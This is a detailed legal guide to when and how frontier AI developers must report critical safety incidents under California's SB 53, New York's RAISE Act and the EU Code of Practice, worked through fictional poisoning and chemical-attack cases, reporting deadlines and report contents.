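| Rules | Time allowed | Starting event |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | "discovering the critical safety incident" |
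| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred", or learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has |
| The EU's Code of Practice | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Becoming "aware of the involvement of their model in the incident" |

None of these periods starts with the attack. The enacted text of California's SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, counts the 15 days from discovery, although an analysis for the California Legislature gives the limit as 15 days "of the incident". Under the analysis's wording, if police took more than a month to connect a poisoning with a chatbot, the developer would miss the deadline before it knew about the case.

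### Discovery in California

SB 53's 15 days run from "discovering" an incident, but the law doesn't define that word. A developer usually learns about an incident in stages. It may hear that people are ill, then that a suspect used its model, and then that the model's answers contributed to the harm. Its lawyers may decide only later that these facts meet the legal definition. If the 15 days ran from the lawyers' decision, a developer could give itself more time by consulting them late. The more natural reading is that a developer has discovered an incident once it knows the facts that meet the definition.

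The 15 days probably don't start until the developer knows those facts. California's time limit for medical negligence claims can also start when the patient "should have discovered" the injury, but SB 53 has no such wording. A classifier alert that no employee has opened therefore probably doesn't start the 15 days.

### New York's two triggers

Suppose 60 wedding guests are seriously ill in hospital. At 9 a.m. on Monday, a reviewer at the developer finds that the suspected poisoner got expert-level help from the company's model. At 5 p.m. on Wednesday, the company's lawyers conclude that the case is a critical safety incident. The report is due at 9 a.m. on Thursday, counting from the reviewer's discovery, but would be due at 5 p.m. on Saturday if the deadline ran from the lawyers' conclusion.

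The Act joins its two triggers with "or" and doesn't specify which one applies when both have occurred. A developer might argue that it can choose the later one. But a company nearly always learns the important facts before it reaches a formal conclusion, so the reasonable-belief trigger would have almost no effect if the developer could ignore it. The safe deadline is Thursday morning. (The determination trigger would still matter if a company concluded on thin evidence that an incident had occurred. It could not later excuse a late report by arguing that the evidence had been too weak.)

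An internal review can't postpone the earlier trigger, because the test depends on the facts the developer has learned, whether or not a committee has discussed them. A company normally counts as knowing what its employees learn while doing their jobs, so the company probably knew on Monday what the reviewer knew.

Several descriptions of the law mention only the determination, including those from the law firm Fisher Phillips and the governor's press release quoted in the New York Law Journal (2025). The state's financial regulator also has an older cybersecurity rule that requires companies to report within 72 hours "after determining" that an incident has occurred (Big I New York, *Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents*). A compliance team that copied its procedure from that rule could easily file an AI report late.

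A planned federal rule on cyberattacks is closer to the RAISE Act. It would give companies in critical industries 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they reasonably believe it has occurred, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). The federal government was still reviewing the rule in October 2026.

### Awareness under the Code

Under the EU's Code, a signatory's reporting period for a death starts only when it becomes aware of its model's involvement. The signatory may have known about the death for weeks before it had any reason to connect it with the model.

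The Code doesn't define awareness, but the European Commission has explained the term in guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products. According to Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations*, a manufacturer must assess every warning immediately, and becomes aware once that first assessment gives a "sufficient degree of certainty" that someone is exploiting a flaw in its product. It doesn't need to have found the root cause or identified the attacker. The guidance doesn't require weekend staffing, so a message left unread on a Saturday doesn't start the reporting period. The Commission would probably interpret the Code similarly.

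The Code's wording is hard to apply when evidence arrives slowly. A reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report, but the period runs from when the signatory knew that the model was involved. Suppose the developer learns on day 0 that the Lyon suspect asked its model about a poison, and on day 14 a toxicology report makes it likely that the conversation is linked to the death. On a literal reading, the ten-day limit expired before the developer had anything to report. A more sensible reading is that a model isn't "involved" in an incident until there is some reason to connect the two. A developer can avoid this argument by counting from the day it first saw the conversation.

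### The deadlines in Measure 9.3

Measure 9.3 of the European Commission's Code sets four deadlines for the initial report, depending on what the model's involvement led to:

| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Two days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights | Five days |
| A person's death | Ten days |
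| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A signatory has two days to report the disruption of a waterworks and ten days to report a death. If an attack on a reservoir caused both, one report within two days would meet both deadlines.

The initial report needs only part of the information that the Code requires in total. Until the incident is resolved, the signatory must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks, updating the initial report and adding what it has learned. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

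An incident is "resolved" when the signatory has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. This doesn't depend on a criminal trial, so a developer could resolve the Lyon case by fixing the failed safeguard and checking that the fix works, even if the suspect's trial were two years away. The signatory decides, at least at first, whether an incident is resolved, and has some incentive to do so early because the four-weekly reports then stop. The Code sets no maximum time for resolving an incident.

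The deadlines for initial reports apply "save in exceptional circumstances", which the Code doesn't define. EU courts generally interpret exceptions narrowly. A court order forbidding disclosure might qualify, and so might a cyberattack that left the company unable to open its records. A slow investigation probably wouldn't, because a signatory can file a report that notes some information is missing. The phrase appears only in the sentence on initial reports, so on a literal reading it doesn't excuse a late intermediate or final report.

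If similar incidents occur within the reporting period, the signatory may include them all in its reports on the first one, as long as it meets the first one's deadlines. For example, if three users in different cities poison people after getting past a safeguard in the same way, the signatory could send one report. The wording is less satisfactory when the harms differ, because grouping could delay a report. If the signatory learns of a serious illness on day 0 and a similar death on day 3, a separate report on the death would be due by day 13, but grouping it with the illness would seem to give the signatory until day 15. A cautious signatory would report the death by day 13.

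### "Without undue delay"

Companies that haven't signed the Code have to decide for themselves what "without undue delay" means. How long they can take depends on the circumstances. A company that took 12 days to report a death because the police had given it the wrong account name might have a good excuse. A company that had a complete report ready on day 2 but filed it on day 9 might have no good excuse, even though a signatory filing that day would meet its ten-day deadline.

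The Commission could defend using the Code's limits as a benchmark by pointing out that Article 73 of the AI Act sets the same limits of two, ten and 15 days for reports about high-risk systems, so lawmakers evidently thought them reasonable. Signatories can't rely on meeting those limits as a complete defence, because Article 55 still binds them and the Code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

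### Incubation periods and rising numbers

Some biological agents don't make people ill until weeks after exposure, so a developer might learn that a user has released one when nobody has symptoms yet. At that point, none of the three reporting periods has started unless the release has already done some other serious harm, such as making a building unusable. Yet a warning to health officials could save the most lives at this stage.

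People may then fall ill over several weeks. In the EU, the first serious illness is enough to start the developer's 15 days. In California and New York, the start depends on whether more than 50 people must actually come to harm, which is unsettled. Suppose the developer already knows that its model helped the attacker. It learns at noon on Monday that five people are seriously ill, and at noon the following Monday that 55 are. New York's deadline is noon on the first Thursday if any harm is enough, but a week later if more than 50 people must have died or suffered serious injury. California's deadline would also move by a week.

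### Outbreaks that look natural

When health officials mistake an attack for a natural outbreak, all three periods may start late, because the developer has no reason to search its records. If the Oregon salmonella attackers had used a chatbot, its developer might not have discovered the misuse until about a year later, when investigators established that the outbreak was deliberate.

None of these rules makes the developer wait for an official finding. Suppose a reviewer had read a conversation about contaminating salad bars in The Dalles and then saw a news report about the outbreak there. That would probably be enough for the developer to suspect, under the Code, that its model was involved. It would probably also be enough for a reasonable belief under New York's law, if the outbreak met the state's definition. In California, the developer could argue more plausibly that it had only a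 suspicion and hadn't yet discovered an incident.

An official statement that an outbreak is natural is still evidence and could make a developer's suspicion unreasonable. If the incident team decides to wait, it should write down what it knew at the time and why that wasn't enough. Without that record, the company may struggle to show a year later that it hadn't ignored the evidence.

### A patient who later dies

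A victim's death can shorten the European deadline. Suppose a signatory learns on day 0 that its model was involved in a serious poisoning. Its report is due by day 15. If the patient dies on day 7, the report is due by day 10 instead, because the ten-day limit for a death also runs from when the signatory learned of the model's involvement.

The Code doesn't specify when the report is due if the patient dies on day 12, after the ten days have passed. The report could be immediately overdue, which would be unfair to a signatory that was on time the day before. Or the signatory could have ten days from when it learns that its model was involved in the death, with the report on the poisoning still due by day 15. A signatory can avoid the problem by treating every life-threatening illness as a ten-day case from the start. If it has already filed its initial report when the patient dies, the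 next intermediate report is the natural place to report the death.

The death matters less in California and New York, where deaths and serious injuries count towards the same total. It doesn't restart the reporting period in either state.

### Slow laboratory results

Laboratories may need days or weeks to identify an agent, and much longer to trace its source. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI took almost seven years to publicly name Bruce Ivins as the attacker. A developer that waited for investigators to identify the attacker before reporting would miss every initial deadline.

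A report to the AI Office or New York doesn't require laboratory proof. If the patients' symptoms match the poison discussed in the suspect's conversations, that may be enough for suspicion or reasonable belief. Slow laboratory results are more likely to matter in California, where a developer could argue that it discovered the incident only when the laboratory confirmed the poison. That argument would be weak if the police had already found the poison in the suspect's kitchen.

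Later laboratory results mainly affect the follow-up reports. If the laboratory finds a different poison from the one in the conversations, the developer may have to withdraw its explanation of what happened. A European incident can also stay unresolved while the developer waits for results it needs to choose the right corrective measures.

### Weekends, holidays and hours

*Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71 of the Council of 3 June 1971* (EUR-Lex, 1971) sets the EU's general rules on counting time for acts of the Council and the Commission. The voluntary Code is not such an act, so the rules probably apply to it only by analogy, if at all.

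Under the regulation, the day of the starting event doesn't count, but weekends and public holidays do. If the last day falls on a weekend or public holiday, the period continues until the end of the next working day. Any period of two days or more must include at least two working days.

This greatly affects the two-day limit for infrastructure. If a signatory becomes aware on a Friday, the deadline is Sunday by a simple count but the end of Tuesday under the regulation. Sunday is the safe choice. The Code gives signatories five "business days" to send the AI Office their safety frameworks but says only "days" for incident reports, which suggests that the drafters meant calendar days. A company in San Francisco should also allow for the time difference, since midnight in Brussels is normally 3 p.m. in California.

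California's rule is similar. Under Counsel Stack's *California § 6800*, the first day doesn't count and the last day does, unless the last day is a holiday. Under Counsel Stack's *California § 6707*, a document due at a state agency on a Saturday or holiday can be filed on the next business day, and the California Board of Equalization (1997) explained that Sundays are holidays for this purpose. So if a developer discovers an incident on a Friday, the fifteenth day is a Saturday and the report is due on Monday.

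In California, Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 12a* extends deadlines in any state law when they fall on a holiday, but it relies on a list in Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 135* that leaves out several state holidays, including Columbus Day and 9 September. If the fifteenth day falls on one of these omitted holidays, the developer should file by that day.

New York's limit is 72 hours, so a weekend can take up most of it. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Construction Law Section 20* excludes the starting day, but it covers periods expressed in days, not hours. It is safer to count from the hour when the developer learned the facts. By that count, if it learned them at 3 p.m. on Friday, the report is due at 3 p.m. on Monday.

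If the 72 hours end on a weekend or public holiday, the developer may have longer. New York State Senate's *Public holiday, Saturday or Sunday in statutes* moves such deadlines to the same hour on the next business day. Under this rule, a developer that learned the facts at 10 a.m. on Thursday would have until 10 a.m. on Monday instead of Sunday. But the rule covers periods "computed from a certain day", and it isn't clear whether a period counted from a particular hour qualifies. The DFS office receives reports through an online portal, so a developer has little reason to risk waiting beyond the 72 hours.

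### Speed and accuracy

The 72-hour limit was one of the most contentious points in the RAISE Act negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips. The New York Law Journal reports that technology companies "aggressively asserted their views" and that the governor softened the bill in response. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the bill's sponsors said opponents had spent millions trying to defeat or weaken it, and presented the 72-hour limit and the reasonable-belief trigger as improvements on California's law. The March 2026 rewrite kept both but applied them to a much smaller set of events.

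The best argument for speed is that other people may be using the same method. If a poisoner has found a way around a model's safeguards, someone else may try it next week, perhaps on another company's model. A regulator that hears within three days can compare the case with other reports and warn people who need to know. California allows 15 days, although one proposal would cut this to 48 hours. The argument is weaker where the police have already been warned within 24 hours, because they are most likely to stop the attacker. The report to the regulator then mostly adds information about the model.

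The argument for accuracy is particularly strong in biology. After three days, a developer may not know which agent made people ill, whether anyone released it deliberately, or whether the suspect also used another company's model. Natural outbreaks are far more common than attacks, so many early suspicions will be wrong. A mistaken report could lead investigators to an innocent scientist, and many such reports would take up the time of a new office with few staff.

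But more time doesn't guarantee better reports. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes a study of 6,308 summary reports that medical device manufacturers sent to the US Food and Drug Administration. The manufacturers had 30 days, but 55% of the reports missed the deadline, and 57% didn't identify a problem with the device or its use. The study didn't compare different deadlines, so it can't show that a shorter one would have worked better.

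A short first report followed by corrections would meet most of the objections on both sides. The Code works this way, and New York's initial report is also brief. New York's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk doesn't cover reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest early mistake shouldn't count as a breach. But under both state laws, a developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report. If it discovers a month later that the poisoner had used a different company's model, the reporting rules don't require it to tell the state. A signatory to the Code would have to correct the mistake in its next report to the AI Office.

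## What each report says and who may read it

A developer could fit its whole report to California or New York on one page. Both states require a reporting form with the same four items, which appear in the California text that Counsel Stack reproduces:

- the date of the critical safety incident
- the reasons why it qualifies as one
- "a short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

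The list doesn't include the model's name, the number of victims or what the developer has done about the problem. Most developers would presumably mention all three in the short statement, but the text doesn't require them to.

Measure 9.2 of the EU's Code of Practice is much more demanding and requires nine items of information. A signatory must give the first seven in its initial report and all nine by its final report, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

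| Item in Measure 9.2 | Due in the initial report? | Nearest item in the state reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | Yes | Date of the incident |
| 2. The harm, and the victim or affected group | Yes | Short and plain statement |
| 3. The chain of events | Yes | Short and plain statement |
| 4. The model involved | Yes | None |
| 5. A description of the evidence of the model's involvement | Yes | Reasons the event qualifies, in part |
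| 6. What the provider has done or intends to do | Yes | None |
| 7. What the provider recommends that the authorities do | Yes | None |
| 8. A root cause analysis | No | None |
| 9. Connected patterns from monitoring, such as near misses | No | None |

A signatory has to provide this information only to the best of its knowledge, and it must note any missing information. More severe incidents require more detail, so a death calls for a fuller report than a short illness.

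### Completing the Commission's template

The Commission issued its template in PDF and Word on 4 November 2025. It said the template would promote consistent and transparent reporting, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). The fields follow the information the Code requires, Digital Policy Alert notes, so an incident team can prepare its answers from the table above. A company that hasn't signed the Code could sensibly use the template too, because the template is meant to demonstrate compliance with Article 55.

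The team should check that it has the right document, because the European Commission has a separate draft template for Article 73 reports on high-risk systems.

A poisoning incident could start when the suspect first asked the model about the poison, when the victim first swallowed it or when the victim fell ill. The Code accepts approximate dates, so the developer can give all three and label them. California and New York call for a single date. The day of the first exposure is probably the best choice, because the incident is the harm, not the conversation that preceded it.

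The second item covers the harm and the person or group affected. "One adult in Lyon, who died in hospital" would normally be enough, and the developer may not know the victim's name. For the chain of events, the developer can describe the conversations from its own records but will depend on the police for details of the poison purchase and the death. It should make clear which facts come from which source.

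If the suspect used several models, the fourth item should include each one that may have contributed. The fifth item only describes the available evidence. For example, the developer could write that it holds 40 conversations from a three-week period and two classifier alerts, without attaching them.

The response might be to ban the account and change the safeguard that failed. The recommendation is optional but may be the most useful item in an emergency. A developer could ask the AI Office to warn other companies about how the suspect got past its safeguards, or ask the authorities not to publicize the case until the police have found the rest of the poison.

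act legal remarks that one would expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The template apparently lacks one, so the developer should write this at the top.

None of the nine items is a legal argument, so a signatory can report a doubtful case without deciding which part of Article 3(49) applies. In California and New York, the developer must explain why the event qualifies. This is awkward if a failed mass attack has killed three people and the company's lawyers think the law requires more than 50 victims. The developer could write that the event qualifies if any harm is enough, and that it is reporting as a precaution.

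A developer may know very little about a model that another company has modified. Governor Hochul's signing memorandum said that a report on such a model could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The replacement bill omits this statement but does not prevent a developer from describing those limits.

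### Where to send the reports

Cal OES receives reports through its cybersecurity centre. Its web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. The page lists the kinds of report people can submit, but it has no instructions on how much detail to include or what to do with dangerous material.

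California's Department of Technology has a separate form for comments on the law. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* warns people not to put confidential information in that form and directs incident reports to the Cal OES centre. A developer that reported an incident through the comment form would expose sensitive information and probably wouldn't have met its duty to report.

According to the National Law Review, a large developer must set up access to New York's portal and confirm that its users have authority to act for the company. It should do this before it faces a 72-hour deadline to file a report. Smaller frontier developers don't have to register, and they can presumably file without registering, since the public can report incidents too.

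A large developer's disclosure statement in New York must name a point of contact, plus a secondary and a tertiary contact. The point of contact receives questions from the DFS office and other government bodies. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed statements, but without these contact details. The bill doesn't require the contacts to be available at night or to know anything about biology, so the company should choose people who can reach its incident team quickly. The developer must also renew the statement after a material change, which probably includes the departure of a named contact.

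The DFS office may make rules requiring more information after an incident, so it could bring New York's short report closer to the European one without a new law. No draft rule on incident reports appears to be public. The guidance that the National Law Review describes covers the summaries of risk from internal use, which are due within 30 days after the end of each quarter.

The office is still small. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the appointment in September. The new employee, Marc Gilman, is deputy director for the RAISE Act, and more staff were due to join him, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. WRFA lists the existing team's expertise as technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI. Neither New York's financial regulator nor California's cybersecurity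 centre seems likely to employ a virologist, so either office may need outside help to assess a biological report, which would mean more people see it.

How to send a report to the AI Office is less clear. Neither act legal's nor Digital Policy Alert's account of the template mentions a portal or address for completed reports. Signatories already send the office their safety frameworks, so they should have a contact there who can agree a secure route in advance.

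### Dangerous details

A complete root cause analysis of a biological attack could help another attacker, because the model's outputs may contain technical instructions and the user's inputs may show how to obtain them.

The state reports raise a smaller version of this problem. To explain why an event qualifies, a developer may want to show that the model's answer wasn't publicly accessible. But naming the one step that no public source contains would show anyone who reads the report which part of the answer is most valuable.

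| Subject | What the report can say | What to keep for separate delivery |
|---|---|---|
| The model's help | The stage of the work and the level of expertise | The full answers |
| The failed safeguard | Which safeguard failed and the general type of method | The exact messages that got past it |
| The search of public sources | The kinds of source checked and the overall result | The particular information that was missing |
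| The user | An account reference | The user's identity and messages |

The Code's wording supports this approach. Measure 9.2 requires "a description" of the outputs, so a signatory doesn't have to quote them. For example, a signatory could show how the model helped by stating that it diagnosed why the user's laboratory work had failed, without repeating the diagnosis.

A summary may still be too vague for the AI Office to judge whether the developer has fixed the problem. The developer can then state in the report that a full record exists and offer to provide it securely. If the developer and the AI Office disagree about what is necessary, the Commission can request documents under Article 91 of the AI Act. The Code has no special procedure for weapon-related material, so the two sides would have to agree on one, such as letting officials read the record on a computer at the developer's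 premises.

The redaction rules are narrow. Signatories may redact their reports as far as other EU law requires, for example to protect personal data, but the Code has no general exception for dangerous information. New York lets developers remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but in the New York State Senate's text that clause covers documents that developers publish, such as safety frameworks, and doesn't mention incident reports. California's equivalent clause has the same limit. Developers can still leave out a recipe without redacting anything, because a "short and plain statement" doesn't need to contain one.

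American law gives two more reasons to describe the conversations instead of attaching them. If the Stored Communications Act applies to chatbots, it may prevent an American developer from sending a user's messages to the AI Office, or to a state office once the emergency is over. American export controls can cover unpublished technical information about making dangerous agents. The company's lawyers should check both before anyone sends a full transcript to the AI Office.

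### Who can read a report afterwards

| Recipient | Can the public request a copy? | Who else may receive it? | Yearly summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | No. It is exempt from the state's public records law. | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | From 2027 |
| DFS office | No. It is exempt from the state's public records law. | Other governmental entities, including the attorney general | From 2028 |
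| AI Office | People can ask, but the Commission can refuse on several grounds. | National authorities, and some regulators outside the EU | None required by Article 55 |

The state exemptions cover only reports submitted to the state office. A developer's 24-hour warning to the police is not such a report, so its confidentiality depends on the rules for police records. The exemptions also don't affect federal law. If Cal OES passes a report to a federal agency, a journalist could request it from that agency, which could withhold it only under an exemption in the federal Freedom of Information Act. That act exempts confidential business information and some law enforcement records, and one of these exemptions would probably apply to most of the report.

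New York gives its office more freedom to share reports than California does. The office may send them to "other governmental entities" without further limit, and it must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. Under the bill, the office may take account of risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, whereas in California, Cal OES and the attorney general must "strongly consider" those risks. California's list of recipients doesn't mention other states or foreign governments, since "appropriate state agencies" most naturally means California's own.

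New York could apparently send a report to Cal OES, but Cal OES has no express permission to send its own reports to New York. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. A secure channel would be safer than email, but it would not settle what California law allows Cal OES to share.

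In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential, and Article 55 applies that rule to incident reports. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data and must protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if it has a confidentiality arrangement with them, so it would need one before sending Cal OES a European report on this basis.

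The EU has no blanket exemption like those in the two states. Under its general regulation on access to documents, people living in the EU can request documents that the Commission holds. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, which should protect instructions for a weapon. It may also refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, but it must consider whether an overriding public interest favours disclosure. The developer should therefore mark the passages it considers dangerous or commercially sensitive and explain why, to help officials decide what to withhold if someone later requests the report.

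### The yearly summaries

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated report each year on the incidents it has reviewed. New York's yearly reports begin a year later. They must also include any information that state's office thinks is relevant to the safety of frontier models, and any changes to the law it recommends.

Both offices must leave out anything that would compromise public safety, trade secrets or a developer's cybersecurity. Removing the developer's name may not conceal its identity. The threshold for misuse is so high that there may be one reportable attack in a year, or none, and an attack that had injured 60 people would already be public knowledge. If a newspaper had named the chatbot, readers could easily identify the company in the summary. The summaries will probably be more informative about deception and loss of control,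 because those incidents may never have reached the news.

### Reports from the public

Anyone can report a suspected critical safety incident to California or New York. A doctor treating a poisoned patient might report one after seeing a chatbot conversation on the patient's phone. The doctor couldn't know whether the developer had used the model internally, and might not know which model was behind the chatbot. The state offices that receive the reports must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

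A public report can also start the developer's 72-hour deadline. Suppose the doctor writes to the DFS office and an official phones the developer's point of contact about the case. If the official passes on enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, the 72 hours start with that call.

Members of the public may also send dangerous material without realising it, as when a worried relative attaches screenshots of the whole conversation. Cal OES could reduce this risk by adding a short warning to its page and a way to arrange separate delivery of such material. New York could do the same on its portal before January.

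### Corrections and records

Neither state law provides a way to withdraw a report. If the laboratory finds that 60 wedding guests had ordinary food poisoning, an amended report is the natural way to tell the state that no critical safety incident occurred. Amendment is optional, but the developer should file one because the state may already have passed the original to other authorities.

Measure 9.4 of the Code requires signatories to keep their documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or of the serious incident, whichever is later. If a conversation in March 2026 led to a death in January 2027, the developer must keep its record of the conversation until at least January 2032. It must keep a root cause analysis dated June 2027 until at least June 2032.

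Neither state sets a retention period for incident reports or the evidence behind them. New York's five-year rule covers only the unredacted versions of published documents. A developer that files in all three places should follow the Code's retention rule for everything. It should also store weapon-related conversations apart from its ordinary records and let very few employees open them, because an archive of successful requests for dangerous help would be worth stealing.

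### Reports as evidence against the developer

Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal compares this assurance to the GDPR's approach to data breaches, where notifying a regulator doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but adds that "whether this principle will hold in practice remains to be seen". On a natural reading, the assurance covers the act of reporting and doesn't stop the Commission from investigating a failure that the report describes.

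The state laws contain no such assurance. The closest provision is New York's, under which a large developer can still argue that another person was responsible for the harm. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act on 17 November 2026. A report that the DFS office passes on may reach that unit.

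Victims might also obtain a report by suing the developer. An exemption from public records law stops members of the public from getting a copy on request, but it doesn't normally prevent a court from ordering a company to hand over its own documents. A first report should therefore separate what the developer has confirmed from what it suspects. For example, if the team knows only that the suspect had asked the model about the same poison, the report shouldn't say that the model's answers caused the death.

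## One attack followed through every filing

The following case is fictional, including the company, the attack and everything the investigators find.

On Saturday 27 February 2027, a man releases a toxic chemical in a conference centre in Albany, New York. Two people die and 55 suffer serious injuries. On Sunday, an associate releases the same chemical in an office in Antwerp, Belgium, and kills one person. The two men had planned the attacks with a chatbot, which gave them expert-level help that wasn't publicly accessible and that contributed materially to both attacks. The company behind the chatbot is a large frontier developer that has signed the Code of Practice and sells the model in California, New York and the EU. The model exceeds every computing threshold.

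The Albany attack alone killed or seriously injured 57 people, so it is a critical safety incident even on the strict reading of the state laws. In the EU, any one of the deaths would be enough to make it a serious incident.

The developer learns of its model's role over several days (all times are New York time):

- On Monday 1 March, police tell the developer that they have found its chatbot on the Albany suspect's phone.
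- At 10:00 on Tuesday 2 March, an employee reads the stored conversations. They support a reasonable belief that the model contributed, and they mention a third site, so another release seems possible.
- At 16:00 on Friday 5 March, an internal committee formally determines that a critical safety incident has occurred.

The case assumes that Congress hasn't overridden the state reporting duties by then. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a House bill that would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting obligations on AI developers. In November 2026 one of the bill's sponsors released an outline of a revised version that would leave in place state laws that are more protective.

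### The seven filings

| Filing | Recipient | Deadline | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency disclosure | A suitable authority, such as the FBI | 10:00 on Wednesday 3 March | Discovery of the imminent danger at 10:00 on 2 March |
| New York report | DFS office | 10:00 on Friday 5 March | Reasonable belief at 10:00 on 2 March |
| First European report | AI Office | Friday 12 March | Awareness of the model's involvement on 2 March |
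| California report | Cal OES | Wednesday 17 March | Discovery on 2 March |
| First intermediate report | AI Office | Friday 9 April | The first European report, if filed on 12 March |
| Second intermediate report | AI Office | Friday 7 May | The intermediate report of 9 April |
| Final European report | AI Office | Monday 19 July | Resolution of the incident on 20 May |

The New York deadline passes six hours before the committee decides. If the developer waits for the committee and files at 17:00 on Friday, the report will be seven hours late. If it counts 72 hours from the committee's decision, it may not file until 16:00 on Monday 8 March, more than three days late.

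If "discovering" an incident means formally determining that one has occurred, California's deadline would be Saturday 20 March, which the state's weekend rule would probably extend to Monday 22 March. The developer would gain little by relying on the later date, because it has already given New York the same four items that California requires and can easily file by 17 March.

Even Tuesday may be too late to start counting. If the police read parts of the conversations to the developer over the phone at 15:00 on Monday, that might have been enough for a reasonable belief. The New York report would then be due at 15:00 on Thursday, and the first European report on 11 March. The developer should record exactly what the police said in that first call and, if in doubt, count from Monday.

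The developer can also report to the AI Office early, but this brings the intermediate reports forward. If it files on 5 March, it still has to file two in this case, on 2 April and 30 April. But if it didn't resolve the incident until 1 June, it would have to file a third on 28 May, which it would have avoided by first filing on 12 March. Telling the AI Office a week sooner seems worth one extra update.

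Illinois would add two reports to Friday morning's work. Under the Illinois General Assembly's Act, the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General must each receive one by 10:00 on 5 March, regardless of when the committee meets. The text of the New York report should serve for both, and one emergency disclosure can satisfy all three states.

The Belgian authorities may also need copies of the European reports, so the developer should ask about this when it first contacts the AI Office.

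### What the developer knows at each date

By Wednesday morning, the developer knows about the third site but not how the attackers got past its safeguards. It phones the FBI and the Belgian police. Although the police contacted the developer first, it still has to disclose the third site because the police may not know about it. A phone call creates no filed document, so the caller should write down the time, the officer's name and what each of them said.

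By 10:00 on Friday, the developer knows the dates and the number of casualties, and it has read the conversations about both attacks. It doesn't yet know whether the attackers also used another company's model, and the laboratory hasn't confirmed the chemical, but New York's form doesn't require either detail. The short statement could read: "A chemical release in Albany on 27 February killed two people and seriously injured 55. Stored conversations indicate that a suspect received expert-level help from our model. We are still investigating how far he relied on it."

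That afternoon, the committee confirms the decision to report. If it had concluded that the event didn't qualify, the developer could have sent New York an amended report explaining why.

On 10 March, one of the injured people in Albany dies. The first European report therefore lists three deaths and 54 serious injuries in Albany, and one death in Antwerp. By 12 March, the laboratory has confirmed the chemical and engineers have identified the safeguard that failed. The developer includes both findings in the report and notes that it doesn't yet know the root cause of the failure.

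The developer can reuse the New York text in its California report, with the new casualty figures. After 17 March it has no more state deadlines, even though the investigation continues. If the police tell the developer on 25 March that the Albany suspect got one important step from another company's model, it must include this in its report to the AI Office by 9 April.

Engineers install a new safeguard in April. In the report of 7 May, the developer says the engineers are still testing it. The tests succeed, and the developer resolves the incident on 20 May. The final report, including the root cause analysis, is due 60 days later.

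The repair may also require documents other than incident reports. If the new safeguard materially changes the developer's safety framework, the New York State Senate's text requires the developer to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days, so by 19 June for a change made on 20 May. The European Commission's Code gives the company five business days after confirming an updated framework to send it to the AI Office. If the company confirms it on 20 May, that deadline is 27 May.

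The New York justification is public, although the related incident report is confidential. Mentioning a recent attack in the justification may reveal which company's model the attackers used, while giving an unrelated reason may be misleading. The developer could instead describe the weakness in general terms, for example by saying that the old safeguard did not recognise dangerous requests spread over many conversations.

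### Keeping the reports consistent

Authorities may compare the reports, since New York can pass its copy to other government bodies. The New York report gives two deaths and the California report gives three. Both figures were correct when the developer filed them, but a reader who sees both may suspect a mistake. Each report should therefore state when its figures were correct, such as "as of 08:00 on 5 March".

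The developer also needs to describe the relationship between the two attacks consistently. If doctors later conclude that seven of the Albany injuries weren't serious, the total there falls from 57 to 50, which is one too few on the strict reading. Adding the Antwerp death would bring the total to 51, but only if the two attacks count as one incident. The developer would be in an awkward position if it had told Cal OES that the attacks were separate and the AI Office that they were one. It could call them "linked releases" in every report and leave open whether they are legally one incident, since the Code allows grouped reports.

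The easiest way to keep the reports consistent is to take every fact from one master chronology. The National Law Review advises developers to record when they learned the relevant facts, who assessed the event and when they made reporting decisions. The chronology should also record each fact's source and whether the developer has confirmed it. An entry might show that the Albany suspect bought a piece of equipment on 3 February, that a police officer told the incident lead about it on 4 March, and that nobody at the company has seen the receipt. The person writing the next report would then know to cite the police as the source of the information about the purchase.

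The chronology should use one time zone. American clocks go forward on 14 March 2027 and European clocks on 28 March, so for two weeks Brussels is five hours ahead of New York instead of six.

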